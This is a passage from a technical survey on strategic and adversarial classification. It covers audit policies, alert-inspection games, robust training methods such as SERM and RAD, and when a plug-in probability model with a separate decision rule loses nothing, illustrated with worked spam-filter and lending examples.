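the agency can still make honesty pay by auditing each of the k recipients with probability B/k. With 100 places and 20 audits, the fine has to be at least four times the value of a place. Few homeless households could pay that. If the fine is only twice the value, a lie that is certain to win a place gains 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4. Uniform auditing of recipients then leaves an incentive to lie that may exceed the best achievable by up to 0.4. With no fine at all, the condition requires the agency to audit every recipient.

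Finding the best policy for k places is NP-hard even with four applicants, so no one knows a method that is fast in every case. Under threshold allocation, the only hard step is identifying the suspicious reports, and this becomes easy if the agency can quickly work out which answers are possible for a person with given records.

Predicting how well an audit policy will work is harder still. Estornell and colleagues show that deciding whether any policy can make everyone truthful is #P-hard even with two applicants, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. This is because a liar's chance of being audited depends on how many honest reports will also look suspicious. The problem is easier in practice for threshold allocation. Simulation gives good estimates when there are many applicants, and exact answers are available for piecewise linear and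 logistic scores if the features have a simple distribution.

### When faking has a price

Equal auditing is optimal because every lie is assumed to be equally easy to tell. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) drops that assumption and lets a lender choose its classifier and its audits together. The lender scores applicants on income, a credential and self-reported assets. Applicants can either raise or fake their income, but they can only earn the credential and only fake the assets.

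Suppose an applicant is one point short of acceptance and each feature has a weight of 1. Earning the credential would cost him 0.6, faking income 0.3, and faking assets 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and being caught is worth −1, so he loses 2 if a fake is caught rather than accepted. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, faking assets has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, and he fakes. At 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, and he earns the credential instead. Faking costs the same as earning the credential at a detection rate of 20% for assets and 15% for income. In general, audits deter faking when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is at least the rent, which is what the applicant saves by faking instead of taking his best honest option.

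This rent depends on the classifier. If the lender doubles the weight on assets and the applicant is still one point short, he needs to fake only half as much. His cost falls to 0.1, the rent rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the lender must detect 25% of fakes to deter him. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, when costs are linear, the classifier affects the audit problem only through such rents. A lender with a fixed classifier can therefore plan its audits from the rents alone. But choosing the classifier before the audits can miss the best combination, because almost any change to the weights changes the rents. If the lender can afford enough detection to deter all faking, a feature such as self-reported assets becomes as useful as it was among honest applicants.

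Allocating inspections is NP-hard when there is a fixed limit on them and applicants can fake different, overlapping sets of features. To deter someone who could fake either income or assets, a lender has to audit both, so auditing only one may achieve nothing. If the lender pays for each inspection and has no fixed limit, it can compute the best way to deter faking in polynomial time.

Estornell and colleagues assume that audits never make mistakes. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti let audits wrongly flag honest people, and find that more auditing is not always better. Suppose unqualified applicants cannot reach the bar honestly, faking costs them 0.2, and the other values are as before. A detection rate of 40% deters them. If audits flag honest applicants at a tenth of that rate, 4% of honest applicants are wrongly flagged. Doubling the detection rate would raise that to 8% and deter no one else.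 A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers few audits and the harshest penalty allowed, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more audits and milder penalties. These results come from theory and simulated populations, not from lenders' records.

### Choosing which alerts to inspect

Security teams with more alerts than they can inspect face a similar allocation problem. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models this as a game in which the defender randomises the order in which she audits alert types. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) let the defender's choice also depend on which alerts have come in.

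The detector stays unchanged in this zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. In each period, false alarms arrive. The attacker, who can see them and knows the defender's policy, launches attacks within his budget, and these raise more alerts. The defender sees only the number of alerts of each type and decides how many of each to inspect within her own budget. She catches an attack if she inspects any of the alerts it raised.

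One intrusion test ran Suricata, an open-source detector, on recorded network traffic. A web attack raised only six alerts, all of a type that also produced about 1,600 false alarms per period. If the defender inspects 500 alerts of that type at random, she catches the attack about 89% of the time. A brute-force attack raised 1,230 alerts among about 7,200 false ones, and 20 random inspections catch it about 96% of the time. The best use of the inspection budget therefore depends on how many alerts each attack raises as well as how serious it is.

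Suricata's built-in priorities don't account for this. The two top-priority alert types left in the test produced about 48,000 false alarms per period. A defender who works through them in order with a budget of 1,000 never reaches the six alerts from the web attack, so an attacker who knows the order runs no risk.

There are too many possible policies to list, so Tong and colleagues build up the game in steps. They start with a simple policy for each side and solve the small game between them. A neural network then learns a good reply to each side's current mixture of policies by trial and error (reinforcement learning). They add these replies to the game and solve it again, repeating until neither side gains much from a new one. This took fewer than 15 rounds in their experiments, but there is no guarantee that the process will stop or that the network has found the attacker's best reply.

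In the 2019 results on the Suricata data, the defender's policy did 50% better than dividing the budget equally among alert types. Equal division did better than using Suricata's priorities. When the defender misjudged the attacker's budget, her losses were only about 5% worse. In a second test, on credit card fraud with an ordinary support vector machine as the detector, the policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives.

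It lost to an earlier game-theoretic method called RIO in one case, when the fraudster greedily chose the most damaging attacks without considering the chance of detection. RIO did 8% better with a small inspection budget and 13% better with a large one. But with the large budget, a fraudster who planned more carefully could make RIO's performance nearly 18% worse. All these tests used simulated attackers that could choose among attacks but couldn't rewrite an attack to raise fewer alerts, so the results don't cover evasion of the detector itself.

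Much of the newer work on alerts has other aims. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that orders the alert queue, with rewards based on what analysts find. According to *I2C-GRPO* (2026), rewards in reinforcement learning for cyber defence typically depend on correct answers, detection quality or the usefulness of the response. A policy can score well on all of these against past attacks and still leave a type of alert that no one inspects. Language models have not removed this problem. *REFINE* (2026) criticises recent triage systems for using static policies, citing CORTEX, a group of cooperating language-model agents that can't update its strategy when an organisation's criteria change.

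*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) also uses game theory to study a defender with a limited budget who randomises over which network links to monitor. In one of its constructions, the attacker uses every available route whatever the defender does, so the defender has no reaction to predict. She still has to find the most valuable set of links within her budget, which is the knapsack problem and is NP-hard by itself.

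## How do robust-learning methods build the adversary into the learner?

Randomised decisions and audits use an existing model's scores. If those scores depend mostly on words that spammers can easily change, a better decision rule can only partly repair the damage. Robust learning instead accounts for the adversary's response when choosing the model's weights. Its methods differ in the response they assume and in whether they solve for it exactly or approximately.

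### Training on the worst permitted change

Under the min-max objective in Vorobeychik's overview, the learner seeks the model with the smallest total error after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to every training example. For a neural network no one can solve this exactly, so the usual method, adversarial training, alternates between attacking the model and adjusting it. The learner takes a small batch of examples and searches for the permitted change to each one that most increases the model's error. It then holds the changed examples fixed, keeps their original labels, and adjusts the model to classify them better. For the next batch, it searches for attacks on the adjusted model.

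With a linear model the search is easy. Suppose a filter gives each message the score 3x₁ + x₂ and treats positive scores as spam, and the attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.5. He does the most damage by lowering both features by 0.5, which reduces the score by 0.5 × (3 + 1) = 2. A spam message that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5 and gets through. In general the worst change lowers the score by ε · Σ_j |w_j|, where ε is the largest permitted shift in each feature and w_j are the weights. Training on examples altered this way therefore favours small weights, except on features that separate the classes well enough to outweigh the added vulnerability.

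For neural networks, the search is approximate. Projected gradient descent starts from the original example, takes a small step in the direction that raises the error fastest, moves the result back if it has left the permitted range, and repeats. For words and other discrete features, a local search tries one change at a time instead. A weak search is a serious problem in either case because the model learns to withstand only milder attacks than a real attacker would find.

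The permitted range is also a guess. Vorobeychik notes that researchers know the usual limits on distance leave out real constraints, such as the need to keep malware working.

### Training on what people would choose

Worst-case training can also guard against changes that nobody wants to make. Suppose half of all loan applicants are unqualified and score −0.6, the other half are qualified and score 0.6, and anyone can move their score by up to 1. A worst-case attacker can raise the unqualified to 0.4 and lower the qualified to −0.4, so no threshold gets more than half of the cases right. But qualified applicants have no reason to lower their own scores. If people only move their scores up, the unqualified can reach at most 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies everyone correctly.

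Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, train on self-interested responses of this kind. In their model, a person with features x presents

Δ_f(x) = the x' that maximises h_f(x') − c(x, x'),

where h_f is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and the learner chooses the model f that minimises

Σ_i L(Δ_f(x_i), y_i, f),

the total error L on what people present. They call this strategic empirical risk minimisation, or SERM. The model appears twice in the sum, because it determines how people change their features and then classifies the result.

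Standard training adjusts the weights in small steps and relies on the error changing smoothly with them. When applicants respond strategically, the error can jump, because a small change in the weights can determine whether an applicant moves all the way to the threshold or stays put. Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the yes-or-no decision with an S-shaped curve and approximate each person's choice by solving a series of easier problems, which usually converges within five rounds. They can then calculate how a small change in the weights would alter what each person presents and include this effect in the update.

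Adversarial training leaves this effect out because it holds the changed examples fixed during the update. Danskin's theorem shows that this is harmless if the attacker maximises the learner's own error and the search finds the best attack. But applicants maximise something other than that error, so an update that leaves out their response can point in the wrong direction.

In the loan example, a decision rule on top of an unchanged model could have moved the threshold just as well. One of Levanon and Rosenfeld's synthetic tests shows why moving the threshold isn't always enough. One feature separated the two classes almost perfectly and another carried no information, but people could raise the first with almost no effort if they lowered the second. Anyone could therefore pass a test that relied on the first feature alone, wherever the threshold was. The best linear classifier gave the two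 features equal weight, and accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 72%. Accuracy rose to 97% when the learner could also change how hard it was for people to alter their features, as a bank might if it issues the credit cards that count towards its loan decisions.

In 2021 tests on the social-network spam data that Hardt and colleagues had used, an ordinary linear model was 81% accurate before gaming and about 54% after it, when guessing would give 50%. SERM restored accuracy to about 80%. Hardt and colleagues' method, which assumed linear costs, reached about 69% when the true costs were nearly linear and fell to 50% as they became less so. SERM had the advantage of training on the same cost function used to simulate the responses.

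Vorobeychik points out that adversarial training can use any method to generate the changed examples, including a model of how human spammers behave, so it doesn't have to assume a worst-case attacker. He finds it striking that Levanon and Rosenfeld never mention adversarial training.

Strategic classification also raises the question of how much burden to place on qualified people, which hardly comes up with spammers. In the loan example, thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 are both perfectly accurate once people respond, but at 1.5 every qualified applicant has to raise their score by 0.9. Optimizing for accuracy alone doesn't favor the lower threshold, so Levanon and Rosenfeld add a penalty for the burden on qualified people. On credit data, a mild penalty reduced this burden with little or no loss of accuracy.

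### Why removing features can backfire

Learners often discard features that add little to their predictions, because a model with fewer features is less likely to fit noise in the training data. Li and Vorobeychik showed in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014) that this can make a model perform worse against an adversary.

Suppose "money" appears in 60% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, while "cash" appears in 10% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. Li and Vorobeychik ranked words by the difference between these frequencies, which is 55 percentage points for "money" and 8 for "cash". A learner that keeps only the highest-ranked words will keep "money", drop "cash", and lose very little accuracy on old mail. The spammer can then write "cash" instead of "money". The advertisement works as well as before, but the filter no longer has a feature for the word it uses.

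In feature cross-substitution, an attacker replaces one feature with another that serves the same purpose. In an email, this can be a deliberate misspelling, such as "claerance" for "clearance". It also happens outside email. Someone writing a malicious Unix script can display a file with "less", "more" or "cat", so a detector that recognizes only one of these commands is easy to evade.

The usual cost functions add up the features that differ, so they count swapping "money" for "cash" as two changes and assign it a high cost. Li and Vorobeychik grouped interchangeable features and let the attacker substitute within a group at a lower cost. In tests on the Enron emails with four kinds of classifier, the classifiers usually needed more words to reach their lowest error when spammers could respond than on unaltered mail. Larger groups of substitutes increased the error.

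Their simplest remedy is to replace each group with a single feature, such as "contains some word for money". This often did better than methods designed for adversaries on the Enron emails, but it did relatively badly on the linguistics-list emails that Dalvi and colleagues had used. The method also requires someone to know in advance which words spammers will treat as interchangeable.

### Solving for the best classifier

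Li and Vorobeychik also developed a method that works out which features to keep while it allows for evasion. It covers linear filters on binary features, where a positive w · x means spam, and chooses the weights w to minimise

Σ_legitimate max(0, 1 + w · x_i) + Σ_spam max(0, 1 − w · x̃_i) + δ · Σ_j |w_j|.

Here x̃_i is the message that spammer i sends after seeing w. The first two sums penalise messages that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. δ controls the size of the last term, which pushes weights to zero and so removes features, but only where the gain in simplicity outweighs the extra opportunities for spammers.

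The hard part is x̃_i. In the earlier linear program for q(x), a set of inequalities was enough to describe the attacker's choice, because whatever he gained the defender lost. In this model he looks for the cheapest way through, which need not be the one that most increases the learner's loss, so the program has to spell out his choice. Li and Vorobeychik list the possible attacks and give each spammer i a yes-or-no variable z_ai, which is 1 for the attack a that he picks. Another yes-or-no variable, r_a, is 1 if the weights let attack a through. For every alternative attack a', the program then requires

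Σ_a z_ai · cost_ai ≤ cost_a'i + M · (1 − r_a'),

where M is a very large number. If a' would get through, the term with M disappears, and the chosen attack can't cost more than a'. If the filter would catch a', the right-hand side is so large that the inequality has no effect. A spammer whose cheapest successful attack exceeds his budget sends his original message.

The yes-or-no variables make this a mixed-integer program, which is generally much harder to solve than a linear program. To reduce its size, Li and Vorobeychik group the spammers into 100 clusters and use constraint generation again, starting with a few random attacks and adding each cluster's response to the latest w. In 2014 they tested the classifiers on emails and internet advertisements, and found much lower error against simulated attackers than with an ordinary support vector machine or Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg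 method. On the linguistics emails, the classifiers used more features when the attacker could make more queries, whereas a method designed only to prevent overfitting would use fewer.

In 2018 they described the solution as optimal, but its optimality depends on finding each spammer's true best response, which is NP-hard even for a linear filter with binary features. To model spammers who minimise their costs, they used a variant of an algorithm that originally finds an attack costing at most twice the minimum. The number of features is a bigger obstacle. Li and colleagues reported in 2016 that the method could handle only 10 to 30 features, far too few for a real spam filter.

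### Retraining on the evasions found so far

Li and colleagues gave up the exact optimum so that their method, RAD (short for "retraining with adversarial examples"), could work with thousands of features. RAD first trains any learner on the original data. For each malicious example, it computes how the sender would change the message to evade the resulting model, labels the changed message malicious and adds it to the data. It then retrains the same learner on all the data collected so far, and stops when the senders' responses add no new examples.

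In the earlier batch of 100 messages, with the words "cheap" and "phonology", suppose the learner estimates the share of spam among each of the four kinds of message, and spammers must use "cheap". The first filter blocks messages that contain "cheap" but not "phonology", so the 20 spammers add "phonology". RAD adds 20 messages with both words, labelled as spam, to the four legitimate ones. This raises the estimated probability of spam for that kind of message from 0 to 0.83, so the retrained filter blocks everything containing "cheap" and the spammers can't evade it.

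After retraining, an ordinary threshold on the filter's scores produces the same rule as the linear program for q(x), which no threshold on the original scores could do. On unaltered mail, the retrained filter makes 14 errors per 100 messages instead of 10.

Retraining does much worse if spammers can also drop "cheap" and still keep half of the message's value. Once the filter blocks messages with both words, the spammers send messages with neither. RAD adds 20 of these to 46 legitimate ones, but the estimated probability of spam is only 0.30, so the filter keeps delivering them. The spammers' response no longer changes, so RAD stops. The final filter scores 56, compared with 60 for no filter and 65 for blocking half of the first row at random. If the spammers had happened to drop "cheap" first, RAD would have stopped immediately with a score of 60.

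This is compatible with the guarantee that Li and colleagues prove. When RAD stops, the model's total loss on the enlarged data is an upper bound on the lowest loss that any model of the same type could achieve on the original training data against these attackers. The bound holds because the enlarged data then contain every attacker's response to the final model. Removing the original malicious messages and all of RAD's additions except these responses cannot increase the total loss, and what remains is the final model's loss against the attackers. The lowest achievable loss cannot be higher than that.

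However, the bound can be loose. In the example, the final filter makes 34 errors on the enlarged data, while a filter that blocks nothing makes only 20 against the same spammers. The provider would be better off without the filter, even though the guarantee holds.

The guarantee also requires the loop to run until it stops by itself, which it always does if the number of possible messages is finite. The attack search has to find the attacker's exact best response, and that response has to be unique. The tie between adding "phonology" and dropping "cheap" violates the uniqueness condition, and the filter scores 56 or 60 depending on how the tie is broken. The provider also can't remove or reweight any of the added messages, even to restore the original balance between spam and legitimate mail. Li and Vorobeychik point out that versions of adversarial training that replace original examples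 with altered ones lose the guarantee for this reason.

If the search sometimes misses the best attack, a weaker bound on the number of errors holds with high probability. With 500 malicious examples and a 1% chance of a miss on each, the bound rises by roughly ten errors at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues reduced the chance of a miss by restarting the search from many random points, and found that they needed relatively few restarts.

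In 2016 experiments on Enron emails with 30 binary features, RAD did nearly as well as the integer program and ran much faster. It also worked on 2,000 word features with logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks. Another test used data from people who had tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. These people were much less effective than the automated attacks, which suggests that results based on optimal attackers may overstate the danger in many settings. Retraining on a model of human behaviour still made the filter more robust against the messages people had written, though ten emails is a small sample.

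RAD is a middle case. The provider can keep its ordinary learning algorithm, whereas SERM and the integer program each require a new one, but the adversary still shapes the model. (Whether an ordinary learner can always be reused in this way is a separate theoretical question.) Because the adversary shapes the model, the provider can't simply put the retrained scores into the linear program for q(x). That program needs p(x) to reflect which attacks spammers would prefer if nothing stopped them, and after retraining p(x) also reflects their disguises.

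### Attackers with known goals

Worst-case training assumes that the attacker wants to cause any error he can, and SERM assumes that the learner knows exactly what people want. In *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024), Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld propose an approach between the two. They argue that treating opponents as purely malicious makes models "unnecessarily conservative", and that a learner often knows something about what an opponent is trying to achieve.

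In their method, strategic training, the learner specifies a set U of goals that the opponent might have and trains against whichever does the most damage. In simplified form, it minimises

Σ_i max_{u in U} l(f(x_i^u; θ), y_i),

where x_i^u is what an opponent with goal u would present in place of x_i. If U contains every possible goal, this becomes adversarial training. A smaller set leaves fewer changes to guard against, so the model has more freedom to fit the data.

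A mail filter might sort messages into an inbox, a promotions folder and a spam folder. Adversarial training protects against every possible confusion, including a friend's letter disguised to land in the spam folder. Training that assumes spammers want to reach the inbox can focus on keeping them out. Ehrenberg and colleagues found that even mild knowledge of the opponent's incentives can help, and that the size of the gain depends on how those incentives relate to the structure of the task.

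This approach is vulnerable to an adversary who knows which goals the learner has assumed. A spammer who finds out that the filter defends only the inbox may settle for the promotions folder, which adversarial training would also have tried to protect. A provider should therefore leave a goal out of U only if it has good reason to think that attackers gain nothing from it. If attackers haven't pursued the goal so far, that is only weak evidence that they gain nothing from it.

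### What robustness costs

The most frequently discussed drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered data, and the size of the loss varies a good deal. Li and colleagues found in 2016 that retraining never made a model significantly worse on unaltered images of handwritten digits, and sometimes improved it. In the two-word case, it added four errors per 100 messages. The loss can be much larger if the expected gaming doesn't happen. A lender that sets its threshold at 1.5 because it expects every qualified applicant to move up from 0.6 will reject any who don't know to do so, and its accuracy will drop from 100% to 50%.

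Computing time depends on the attack search. Each step of projected gradient descent takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation. RAD usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds in the 2016 experiments, and each round requires training the model and searching for an attack on every malicious example. Clustering the malicious examples reduces computing time, as does using a learner that can be updated one message at a time, because it needs to process only the new messages.

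A wrong assumption about how people will respond can greatly reduce a learner's accuracy. Levanon and Rosenfeld tested a learner trained with far too high an estimate of the cost of gaming. It reached 74% accuracy, while one trained with the true cost reached nearly 100%. Training for the worst case over a range of possible costs brought accuracy to 91%. In another test, people could move only along a curve, but the learner was trained as if they could move in any direction. Its accuracy was 52%, while a model that ignored gaming reached 89%. Learning the shape of the curve from the data raised accuracy to 98%. Some wrong assumptions matter much less. Li and colleagues found that RAD still worked well when they trained it on an exponential cost function and the attacker's true costs were quadratic.

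Because of these drawbacks, some researchers question whether most organisations need robust models. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that many threats don't justify a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or a measure outside the model works better, though they identify cases where a deployment does need one.

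Robust learning also makes assumptions about the adversary harder to revise, since they are built into the model's weights. If spammers find a new set of synonyms, a provider that used RAD has to generate new attacks and retrain, which requires the training data and control over the learner. A provider that kept the adversary in the decision rule can update its estimate of the cost of a disguise and re-solve for q(x) with the same model.

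## Under what conditions does the separation lose nothing?

The separation lets the provider revise assumptions without retraining, and in principle it need not lead to worse decisions than a robust classifier would make. A robust classifier assigns a decision to every input, so it is one of the functions q(x) that the provider could have chosen directly. The best q(x) is therefore at least as good as the best robust classifier, however it was trained. The difficulty is finding that q(x) when the learner supplies only p(x), an estimate that assumes nobody will react.

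### Why p(x) is enough

The derivation below is original and not a published theorem, though its last step extends a textbook result about ordinary classifiers.

Let x be a sender's true features. The provider announces q, the sender responds, and the provider gets some value from the outcome. Write u₁(x, q) for the value it expects if the sender is malicious, and u₀(x, q) for the value if he is legitimate. Both already include the response. If a spammer with features x would add four words about phonology and get through, u₁(x, q) is the harm done by that delivered message. The value of the rule is then

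V(q) = E_x[ p(x) · u₁(x, q) + (1 − p(x)) · u₀(x, q) ]
= E_x[ u₀(x, q) + p(x) · (u₁(x, q) − u₀(x, q)) ],

where E_x is the average over the true features of everyone the provider deals with.

The response can be a complicated function of q, but it affects only u₁ and u₀, which the provider can compute from the manipulation costs without any labels. The labels matter only through p(x), and V is linear in p(x). Anyone who knows p(x) and how common each x is can therefore calculate the value of every rule and choose the best. A robust learner given the same data can learn nothing more from the labels.

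Linearity also means that the provider doesn't need to know how uncertain the estimate of p(x) is. If p(x) is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, every rule has the same expected value as if p(x) were 0.7.

The argument allows responses to depend on true features, the announced rule and known costs. They can also depend on the label, as when spammers disguise their messages and legitimate senders don't. But they can't depend on p(x). If p(x) enters the opponent's payoff, changing it also changes the response, and V is no longer linear.

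The formula uses p only at people's true features, not the features they present. The linear program could therefore correctly block messages containing both "cheap" and "phonology", even though p(x) was zero for them, by using the probability for the spammers' original messages.

### What an error in p(x) costs

No learner estimates p(x) perfectly. Suppose it supplies p̂(x), which is off by ε on average over the true inputs, and suppose the label never changes the value of a case by more than M, so that |u₁(x, q) − u₀(x, q)| ≤ M for every x and q. Let V̂(q) be the value the provider calculates with p̂ in place of p. For any rule,

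|V̂(q) − V(q)| ≤ E_x[ |p̂(x) − p(x)| · |u₁(x, q) − u₀(x, q)| ] ≤ Mε.

The provider picks the rule that looks best under V̂. It may overrate that rule by up to Mε and underrate the best rule by up to Mε, so it loses at most 2Mε. Stopping constraint generation early, with a remaining gap of δ, raises this bound to 2Mε + δ. The argument also holds with an inspection budget, provided that whether a rule fits the budget doesn't depend on p.

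When nobody manipulates and the value of a rule is its accuracy, M is 1 and the bound becomes 2ε. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) states this textbook result as its starting point. A plug-in classifier estimates p(x) and then acts as if the estimate were true. The factor of two can't be improved. If the true probability is 0.51 for every message and the model gives 0.4999, the filter delivers everything and is wrong 51% of the time instead of 49%, so a model error of about one percentage point lowers accuracy by two.

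M is large when the stakes are high. With the payoffs that Dalvi and colleagues used, blocking a legitimate message loses ten points and M is 11, so an average error of 0.01 lowers the payoff by at most 0.22 points per message. When the penalty is 1,000, M is 1,001 and the same error gives a bound of about 20 points. Losses of that order can happen. If the model gives a message a 0.999 probability of being spam and the true probability is 0.989, the filter blocks it, and the expected payoff is about 9 points lower than if the filter had delivered it.

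The loss is often much smaller than the bound, because an error in p(x) matters only if it changes which rule looks best. In the two-word case, where the spammers could alter either word, 20 of the 30 messages that contained only "cheap" were spam. Suppose the learner had estimated 17. Its average error over all 100 messages would be 0.03, and since M is 2 in that model, the bound allows a loss of 12 points. But the best rule is still to block half of those 30 messages, so the provider loses nothing.

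Even without an adversary, separation was once thought to have a statistical disadvantage. Researchers had conjectured that plug-in classifiers generally need more data than classifiers fitted directly for accuracy, because estimating a whole probability function looks harder than finding a boundary between two classes. Audibert and Tsybakov disproved this conjecture. If few inputs have a probability close to one half, plug-in classifiers can learn very fast, because most errors in estimating p(x) then don't change the decision. Their theorem doesn't cover people who respond to the rule, and with an adversary, the inputs where precision matters may not be those with probabilities near one half.

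### What the argument assumes

The derivation needs training data that nobody manipulated, responses the provider can predict, labels that stay the same when people manipulate, and a decision rule that receives the inputs.

If earlier senders were already disguising their mail, the learner estimates the wrong probability and the provider misjudges how common each x is.

Work in this field usually assumes that responses are known. As Podimata puts it, the decision-maker generally knows what people value and what changes cost them, and lacks only their true features. This assumption matters because no bound like 2Mε protects a provider that gets the costs wrong. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that for a broad class of costs, even a small error in the costs can reduce accuracy to a trivial level in the worst case. In the earlier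 loan example, a threshold of 0.5 was perfectly accurate when everyone could raise their score by up to 1. If people can raise it by 1.2, the unqualified get from −0.6 to 0.6, everyone gets a loan, and accuracy drops to 50%, even with a perfect p(x).

For the separation to lose nothing, labels have to stay fixed, because p(x) describes a person with features x who hasn't changed anything. It is the wrong probability for someone who has really improved. Some separation may still be possible when labels change. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) shows that if a model gives the true probability of each outcome for every person and every possible decision, finding the best rule is still a simple optimisation. But such a model can be arbitrarily complex and generally can't be obtained.

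Finally, q has to be a function of x. A provider that buys a finished filter and receives only its score can't use the features the score leaves out. Even when the score reflects every feature, a threshold on it may combine them wrongly.

### A feature that attackers can fake

Suppose a website has equal numbers of attackers and benign users, and sees two things about each. Feature m matches the true label 95% of the time, and attackers can fake it for free. Feature r matches the label 80% of the time, and nobody can fake it. Given the label, the two are independent. Benign users never manipulate anything. Before any faking, the four kinds of user look like this:

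| m looks | r looks | Share of attackers | Share of benign users | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| malicious | malicious | 76% | 1% | 0.987 |
| malicious | benign | 19% | 4% | 0.826 |
| benign | malicious | 4% | 19% | 0.174 |
| benign | benign | 1% | 76% | 0.013 |

The usual threshold of 0.5 blocks everyone who looks malicious on m. On old data it is wrong 5% of the time. Once the site uses this threshold, every attacker fakes m and gets in, while the site still blocks 5% of benign users. The average error over the two classes is (100 + 5)/2 = 52.5%, which is worse than the 50% error from blocking nobody.

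Lowering the threshold to 0.1 helps a lot, because the site then admits only users who look benign on both features. Attackers still fake m, but 80% of them look malicious on r, which they can't change, so 20% get in. The site blocks 24% of benign users, for an average error of 22%. No other threshold does as well, and randomising the threshold doesn't help.

A rule that sees both features can ignore m and block everyone who looks malicious on r. It admits 20% of attackers and blocks 20% of benign users, for an error of 20%. No rule, even a randomised one, can do better. Attackers with a given r choose whichever value of m is less likely to be blocked, so treating the two values differently only blocks more benign users. Since every robust classifier is also a rule on m and r, the best robust classifier also has an error of 20%.

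The remaining two points come from the users in the second row, who make up 4% of benign users. Their score of 0.826 is higher than the 0.174 of the users in the third row, whom the site needs to block, and any threshold that blocks the lower score also blocks the higher one. A more flexible rule could block the third row and admit the second using the score alone, because the four scores are all different and m and r can be recovered from each one. This would usually fail with many features or a rounded score.

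Suppose the learner had used only m. On clean data this model is as accurate as the one that uses both features, because adding r never moves a prediction across 0.5. But its score is either 0.95 or 0.05, and attackers can choose which one they get. If a rule based only on this score blocks the low score with probability a, and the high score at least as often, attackers will choose the low score. The rule then admits a fraction 1 − a of attackers and blocks at least a fraction a of benign users, so the average of the two error rates is at least 50%, no better than a coin toss.

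If the rule can also use r, the site's error returns to 20%, even though the model does not use r. In clean data, 77% of users who look malicious on r also look malicious on m, and the model gives those users a 95% chance of being attackers. When the site puts the model's scores and the frequencies of the four kinds of user into V(q), the best rule is again to block on r alone. The site expects an error of 25.7%, but the actual error is 20%. The model's average error here is 0.057, so the bound allows a loss of up to 11.4 points, but the actual loss is zero. This works because r is correlated with m. If r had predicted the label but been unrelated to m in the data, the site would have needed labels to discover that r was useful.

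The example also shows that calibration isn't enough. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 95%, about 95% turn out positive. The model that uses only m is perfectly calibrated on clean data. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and Talwar, 2025) explains that normally someone who wants to minimise a proper loss (one that rewards honest probabilities) can't do better by adjusting a perfectly calibrated prediction. But with attackers responding, adjusting the threshold on the calibrated two-feature score cut the error from 52.5% to 22%, and no adjustment of the m-only score could get below 50%. The 2Mε bound therefore needs p̂(x) to be close to the true probability for most individual inputs.

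This affects how to train the unchanged learner. Training only for accuracy gives no incentive to keep r, whereas training on logistic loss does, because r sharpens the probabilities and lowers the average loss from about 0.20 to 0.16. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) describes the ordinary version of separation this way. Logistic loss is lowest when the model outputs the true probability of each class, and the decision-maker's preferences are used afterwards to choose the decision with the highest expected utility under those probabilities. The adversary can be accounted for at that same step, but the learner then has to keep features that would make no difference to an ordinary decision.

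### Hardt and colleagues' separable costs

Knowing p(x) doesn't make the best rule easy to compute. Hardt and colleagues found a family of cost functions for which it is. A cost is separable if

c(x, x') = max(0, c₂(x') − c₁(x)),

so that it depends on a number attached to where someone starts and a number attached to where they end up. In the simplest case both come from the same function g, which gives the cost of being in each state. A family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 more books, and a family that gets rid of books pays nothing.

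In this model acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so people will bear a cost of up to 2 to change the decision. Of all the inputs a classifier accepts, the one with the lowest c₂ costs everyone the least to reach, so only its c₂ value, s, affects who can get accepted. The decision-maker therefore loses nothing by replacing the classifier with a threshold s on c₂, which accepts the people with c₁(x) above s − 2.

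The algorithm must still choose the threshold s. For each past applicant, it finds the highest threshold that this person would still think worth reaching. It then counts how many labels in the old data each of these thresholds would get wrong after everyone had responded, and picks the one with the fewest errors. Suppose six past applicants had cost levels from 1 to 6, and those at levels 3, 4 and 6 were qualified. Accepting everyone whose true level is at least 3 makes one mistake, and every other cutoff makes more. The algorithm therefore sets s just under 5. The applicant at level 3 can reach it at a cost of just under 2. The applicant at level 2 stays where he is, because reaching it would cost almost 3, which is more than acceptance is worth to him.

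The algorithm uses the labels only to place one cutoff and never fits a model of who is qualified. This is why Hardt and colleagues can prove that it works efficiently even when the true pattern of qualification is computationally hard to learn. The amount of data it needs also doesn't depend on the number of features, although the guarantee is loose. Their formula requires about 400,000 examples to come within ten percentage points of the best possible accuracy with 95% confidence, far more than one would expect for choosing a single number.

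Separation loses nothing here, because a provider that already has p(x) can do the same calculation by averaging p(x) over everyone at each cost level. The resulting rule is a threshold on cost. A threshold on p(x) could do very badly, because two inputs at the same cost level can have very different probabilities, and people can move between them at no cost.

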